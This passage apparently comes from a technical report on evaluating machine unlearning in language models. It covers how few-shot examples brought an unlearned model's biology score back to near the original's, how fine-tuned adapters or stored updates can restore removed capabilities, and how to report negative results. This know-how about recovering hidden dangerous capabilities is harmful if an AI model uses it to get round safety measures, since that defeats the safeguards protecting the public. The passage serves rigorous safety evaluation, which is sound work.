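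### Information supplied in the prompt

Removing knowledge from the weights does not stop a user from supplying it in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (2024) makes this argument even for exact unlearning. Tse and colleagues note the same limit for models trained on filtered text, which can still use dangerous information from a search tool.

A correct answer from a model with a browser is poor evidence that unlearning failed, because the model may have found the answer online. An evaluator can find out what the weights contribute by running the test with and without the browser and giving a control model the same documents. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) describes how unlearning can impair a model's use of forgotten knowledge even when the prompt states it, so a wrong answer may reflect trouble using the text it was given.

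Prompts with related examples, by contrast, need not contain the answer. Sondej and colleagues put five solved biology questions, none of them from the test, before each test question. The NPO model's score rose from 13.9% to 51.1%, almost the same as the original model's 51.7% with the same examples, so the knowledge must have been in the weights.

RepSelect's score stayed at 0.1%. If this is accuracy, as the paper's tables label it, guessing would give 25%. A score so far below chance suggests the model no longer answers in the expected form, so it is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

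### Handling an elicited model

Eliciting a dangerous capability by fine-tuning produces a more dangerous model, at least temporarily. Tse and colleagues warn that a single modified copy can spread to many people who could not have made it themselves. An adapter is especially easy to copy. RepSelect's adapter would take up about 28 megabytes at two bytes per value and would work with any copy of the original model.

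OpenAI did not release the weights of its maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss and described the training only in general terms, which protects the public but prevents outsiders from checking the result. Sondej and colleagues avoided collecting new harmful text by using existing public benchmarks.

A researcher can delete RepSelect's adapter as soon as the gradient is complete, without saving it to disk. The stored update also needs protection, because anyone who has both the update and the unlearned weights can restore the original model.

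### Wording a negative result

When evaluators fail to recover a capability, they have shown only that the methods they tried did not recover it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning lowered a model's score on the forgotten material from 78.9 to 0, and four-bit compression, reworded questions, a jailbreak and five worked examples all left it at 0.03 or less. The paper concludes only that the information "remains inaccessible under inference-time interventions and lightweight modifications", which leaves open what fine-tuning would recover.

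OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise states the elicitation effort in its conclusion, which holds "even with robust fine-tuning that leveraged OpenAI's field-leading training stack". Readers still need figures to compare tests. *Deep Ignorance* lists the number of fine-tuning steps that earlier studies tried, but cautions that their models, data and batch sizes also differed, and one study gave no such details. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) warns that evaluations of this kind can easily mislead readers.

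An attacker needs only one recipe that works, and one may exist even after many others have failed. If a fraction $q$ of all plausible recipes would succeed, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen recipes all fail is $(1-q)^n$. Even if $q$ were almost 10%, 30 recipes would all fail about one time in twenty. Evaluators don't choose recipes at random, so this calculation is only an illustration.

A useful report of a negative result might therefore read: "We tried LoRA and full fine-tuning at six learning rates, with up to 3,000 examples and 10,000 steps, using English questions and no tools. The best version scored 29% on held-out questions, compared with 28% for a control that never learned the subject. The margin of error was 3 points."
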